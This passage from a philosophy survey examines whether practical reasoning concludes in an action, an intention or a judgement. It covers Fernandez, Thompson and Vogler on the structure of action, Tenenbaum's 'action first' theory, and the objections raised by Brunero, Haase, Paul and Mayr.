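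Raz can resist the second step. He counts the ability to form intentions among our rational powers. He could say that someone acts from her judgement when this ability responds to it, even though the judgement and the response are distinct. Fix would answer that, on this view, the judgement itself is no more practical than a judgement about a tree.

The argument weakens the intention view less, because on Fix's account deciding to cook is already an exercise of practical reason. He also avoids the phrase "practical reasoning" because philosophers use it for different things. Someone could accept that practical reason is the will and still hold that reasoning ends when a person decides.

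### Fernandez on getting things right and making things happen

Fernandez argues for the action view from two features of practical thought. Practical thought has to be subject to objective standards, so that people can be wrong about what they should do. It also has to change the world to count as practical.

Fernandez thinks that opponents of the action view make these features look incompatible. If the conclusion is a judgement, it can be correct or incorrect, but something else has to produce the movement. If the conclusion is whatever sets the body in motion, it is effective but can't be correct or incorrect. Fernandez calls this a false choice. He blames it partly on the idea that the principles of good reasoning stand outside the actions they apply to, as a speed limit stands outside the driving it regulates. In his view, practical reasoning gives an action a principle of its own,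 which makes it the action it is.

Suppose the climber does let go deliberately. The principle "letting go to be rid of the weight" explains why he opens his fingers, why he shakes the rope off his glove, and why he stops once the rope is gone. Without this principle, his hand would merely open, as it did in Davidson's case. We can also assess the principle. Letting go is an effective way to get rid of the weight and a terrible thing to do. So the principle that organises his movement is also what we judge when we judge his reasoning, and we don't need a separate link between the movement and the reasoning.

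Fernandez takes the idea from Aristotle and thinks it also shows how human movement is like the movement of other animals and how it differs. A thirsty dog that goes to its bowl is also moving for the sake of something, but people can ask whether what they are moving for is worth having.

The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who holds both the belief view and the view that the will is merely a mechanism. It is less clearly a problem for Broome, because an intention to register for a conference can be rationally permitted or not and also normally leads to registering. Fernandez can object that "normally leads to" raises the same problem as Davidson's climber. Broome would then need to appeal to the right kind of causation or to an executive capacity, whereas Fernandez needs neither.

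His view is less plausible for some interrupted actions. In a sentence that Price quotes, Fernandez writes, "The reasoning has not reached its completion until the action has." If a woman has built most of a house and knows exactly how to do the rest, but falls ill before putting on the last few roof tiles, Fernandez has to say that her reasoning is unfinished too. This is plausible if she still had problems to solve, but much less so if only routine work was left. Price's own version of the action view avoids this result, because he thinks that a person draws the conclusion in *starting* to act.

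### Actions as parts of actions

Michael Thompson goes further than Fernandez and questions whether there are two things to connect. He begins with ordinary explanations of action. A cook who is asked why she is chopping nuts can say, "I'm making a salad." Her answer explains the chopping by a larger action that it is part of, without mentioning any mental state. Thompson calls such explanations naive rationalisations.

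Thompson holds that an action in progress is a process that can already explain its parts, even if it is never completed. If a friend stops someone on the way to buy coffee, the fact that they were buying coffee still explains why they set out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out Thompson's argument about why people nevertheless say things like "I want to make a salad." Thompson imagines a society that has only naive rationalisations. Its members would say that they are chopping nuts because they are making a salad, even if they were still washing the watercress, and would then have to admit that they aren't chopping any nuts. To avoid the confusion, they might start to say "I'm going to chop nuts" for a step they haven't reached, "I intend to" when they are still planning, and "I want to" when they haven't begun to plan. Thompson concludes that people use these phrases to show how far along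 an action is, and that philosophers are wrong to take them as names for inner states that set the body moving.

If he is right, we should begin by asking what larger action a movement belongs to, not how an intention causes it. The deliberate climber's fingers open as part of getting rid of the weight, while the unnerved climber's fingers open without this being part of anything he is doing.

The story about the imaginary society shows how people could have come to use words like "want" without naming a state, but it doesn't show that no such state exists. People who at first used "fever" only to report that someone felt hot could later discover a bodily condition that explained the heat. Davidson's man who never starts his squirrel house is also still awkward for Thompson, since there is no progress that "I intend to" could describe.

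Candace Vogler also explains reasons by the structure of actions. She thinks most actions are a series of steps towards a stopping point, and it is rational to take a step if it leads there. A cook who keeps chopping nuts after she has finished the salad is acting irrationally, whatever is going on in her mind. Vogler thinks that any, or almost any, reason to do something has to come with a reason of this part-whole kind. So a person can be thoroughly wicked without being irrational, as long as her steps lead where she is going. On this view, there would be nothing wrong with the murderous climber's *reasoning*, although Korsgaard and other Kantians would disagree.

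Thompson holds that every action consists of smaller actions. Anscombe thought this division stops somewhere, since the man at the pump can't say how he is flexing his arm muscles, and flexing them is normally not a further intentional action. If Anscombe is right, even a defender of the action view needs physiology to explain how the smallest intentional movements come about. The unnerved climber's trouble arises at this level, so the action view may not remove the question of how his hand came to open.

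### From doing one thing to doing another

If one action can explain another, perhaps reasoning can begin with an action as well as end in one. Eric Wiland defends this idea in *In the Beginning Was the Doing* (2013). When someone browsing journal abstracts reasons her way to reading a particular article, Wiland takes her browsing to be a premise. He finds support in Hume's claim that a conclusion about what ought to be done follows only if one of the premises is also about what ought to be done. He argues that, similarly, an action follows only if one of the premises is an action.

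The comparison is suggestive, but a defender of the intention view could use it too. If a conclusion has to resemble one of its premises, we should expect reasoning like Broome's, which moves from an intention to attend a conference to an intention to register for it.

Tenenbaum's *Rational Powers in Action* (2020) builds a theory of instrumental rationality on this idea, and he summarises it in a 2023 symposium on the book in *Philosophical Inquiries*. His basic example is a person who is making a cake and therefore makes the batter. Her reasoning starts from one intentional action, making the cake, and concludes in another, making the batter. She also needs to know that making batter is a means to making a cake, but she doesn't need a preference or an intention separate from what she is doing.

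The main rival to Tenenbaum's view is decision theory, on which people should choose whatever has the highest expected value for them. He thinks choosing well isn't enough for acting rationally. Suppose Mary rightly prefers this apple to that pear, and she gets the apple by climbing an electric fence that will predictably destroy her sense of taste. She acts foolishly even though her preference is sound. He made a similar point about the person who walked through the computer to reach the light switch.

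His more original argument is about time. While baking her cake, the cook turns on the oven, checks on the cat, whips the eggs, listens to the radio and measures the flour. Checking on the cat and listening to the radio are gaps in the baking, because she doesn't do them for the sake of the cake. But the baking still limits what she can do in the gaps. If a friend calls to ask for help moving house, she will say she can't come because she is baking a cake.

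Listening to the radio for another millisecond will never ruin her cake, and at each moment she might prefer to hear a little more. But if she always acts on that preference, she will end up without a cake. Tenenbaum concludes that a person can be rational at every moment of a period and still be irrational over the period as a whole. Her attitudes at any one moment would not show what went wrong, because the failure is in how she pursued her end over time.

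This is a good reason to evaluate what people do over time as well as what they think at each moment. It doesn't show that their action is the conclusion of their reasoning. Bratman also thinks the rationality of a choice can depend on a person's earlier plans, but he treats those plans as states of mind. He could say that the cook has a plan to bake a cake and is failing to carry it out. Tenenbaum answers that a separate theory of plans is unnecessary, because the requirement to take the means to what one is doing already explains what the cook is doing wrong.

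### The swimmer who never registered

Several contributors to the symposium doubted that every case of instrumental reasoning begins with an action. Brunero describes a person who has decided to swim in a race tomorrow. She believes she must register online, and registration is about to close, but she has no intention of registering. This seems plainly irrational, yet she may have done nothing towards swimming in the race, so it is hard to find the action she is failing to pursue.

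Tenenbaum treats a future intention as an action with a gap at the start. Brunero replies that a gap needs something around it, and if the swimmer never does anything about the race, her whole action is a gap. In *Tenenbaum on instrumental reason and the end of procrastination*, Haase (2023) raises a similar problem. Tenenbaum describes an action as an event or process in the external world, but if the swimmer's action has no active parts, it seems to exist only in her mind.

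Tenenbaum answers that the swimmer has already begun if she has turned down a party or moved a meeting because of the race. This covers most real swimmers. If she has done nothing, he suggests, she may seem irrational to us because the beliefs that her intentions involve conflict. This is close to the cognitivism that Broome opposed with his forgetful shopper. Brunero would allow both intentions and actions as starting points, which would save most of Tenenbaum's theory but give up the claim that actions alone are basic.

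In another of Brunero's examples, Patty chairs a philosophy department and wants permission to hire a logician. The only method she is sure would work is blackmailing the dean. She refuses and lobbies a committee instead, although this may fail. Tenenbaum's theory requires people to take means they know to be sufficient for what they are doing. Patty isn't doing that, but she doesn't seem irrational.

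Tenenbaum says that Patty is *trying* to get a hire, and that lobbying is sufficient for that. Brunero objects that she would describe her goal as getting a hire. The case of the tennis player who waited for the wind to drop raised the same worry, since a person who aims only to try could ignore her chances of success. Tenenbaum now says that trying has its own standards, so that, other things being equal, someone trying to do something takes whichever way is more likely to succeed. That removes much of the worry, but the standard seems to come from the hire itself, which is what Patty wants.

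### Where does success come in?

Tenenbaum says that reasoning extends to the movements of a person's limbs. Paul and Haase ask whether it also extends to the results of those movements. Paul's example is a thirsty man who drinks a glass of petrol, believing it is water. His reasoning seems faultless, but Tenenbaum states his principle in terms of what people *know* about means, and this man doesn't know that drinking from the glass is a means to quenching his thirst. Tenenbaum replies that anyone who thinks the man is rational can replace "know" with "believe" in the principle. That change implies that the man exercises his reason just as well as someone who drinks water, so his rationality doesn't depend on his getting anything done.

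Haase's objection concerns actions that have a natural end, such as building a house. For Tenenbaum, practical reasoning concludes in an action in progress. But someone can be building a house that is never completed, so this reasoning seems to stop short of the builder's aim. Haase thinks the reasoning properly concludes only when the builder has completed the house, and that its starting point and conclusion are therefore different kinds of thing.

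Tenenbaum agrees that agency should extend to the completed action. He imagines a host who is filling a guest's bowl with soup but gets distracted and keeps pouring until the soup runs over the table. The host hasn't completed the action of filling the bowl, even though the bowl was full at one point. To complete it, he has to be aware that the bowl is full and stop. Tenenbaum presents these thoughts as tentative. The example suggests that finishing well is part of acting well, but it also brings back the difficulty Fernandez faced, because a host who is interrupted halfway through pouring may have had nothing left to work out.

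### Explaining the link or redescribing it

Suppose the climber has decided to let go in a moment, but his nerves loosen his grip first. If a future intention is already an action with a gap at the start, he was already getting rid of the weight when his hand opened. Tenenbaum then has to explain why the hand's opening wasn't part of that action. He and Thompson can both say that the climber didn't open it *for the sake of* getting rid of the weight. Fix can deny that the hand opened because its opening would realise the climber's thought. These answers are all correct, but each uses another phrase in place of "in the right way".

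A causal theorist could complain that they have only redescribed the link. They can answer that they never set out to build actions from simpler parts. Tenenbaum calls his theory "action first" and compares it with "knowledge first" theories in epistemology. Suppose a woman looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right. She has a true belief about the time and a good reason for it, but she doesn't know what time it is. After many attempts to say what else knowledge requires, some philosophers took knowledge as basic and explained mere belief by its relation to knowledge. The climber is like her, since his attitudes and his movement match by luck. So the long search for the right kind of causation gives us some reason to take intentional action as basic too.

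Taking action as basic and understanding an intention as a readiness to act doesn't settle where reasoning ends. Someone could accept both ideas and still hold that a person has finished working out what to do once she has the intention. The two sides would then have a narrower disagreement about agency. Tenenbaum holds that people use one rational power both to decide and to act, while Paul holds that they reason their way to a decision and then use another power to carry it out.

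Tenenbaum's exchange with Erasmus Mayr makes this difference look smaller. Mayr wants to read *War and Peace* during a beach holiday, but at each moment he would prefer to do something else. As Tenenbaum reports the objection, a principle of reading often enough doesn't help Mayr decide whether to read another chapter *now*. Tenenbaum accepts this and gives the example of a frightened skydiver at the open door of a plane. She needs a little time to collect herself, but if she waits too long, the crew will close the door. She can conclude by reasoning that she should jump soon enough, but she can't work out the exact moment at which she must start to bend her legs.

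This seems right, and it means her reasons don't explain why she jumps at one moment rather than half a second later. Tenenbaum can still say she is jumping for a reason, since any moment in that short period would have been soon enough. Paul would say that an executive capacity gets her legs moving, the same one that lets a person pick up a pen.
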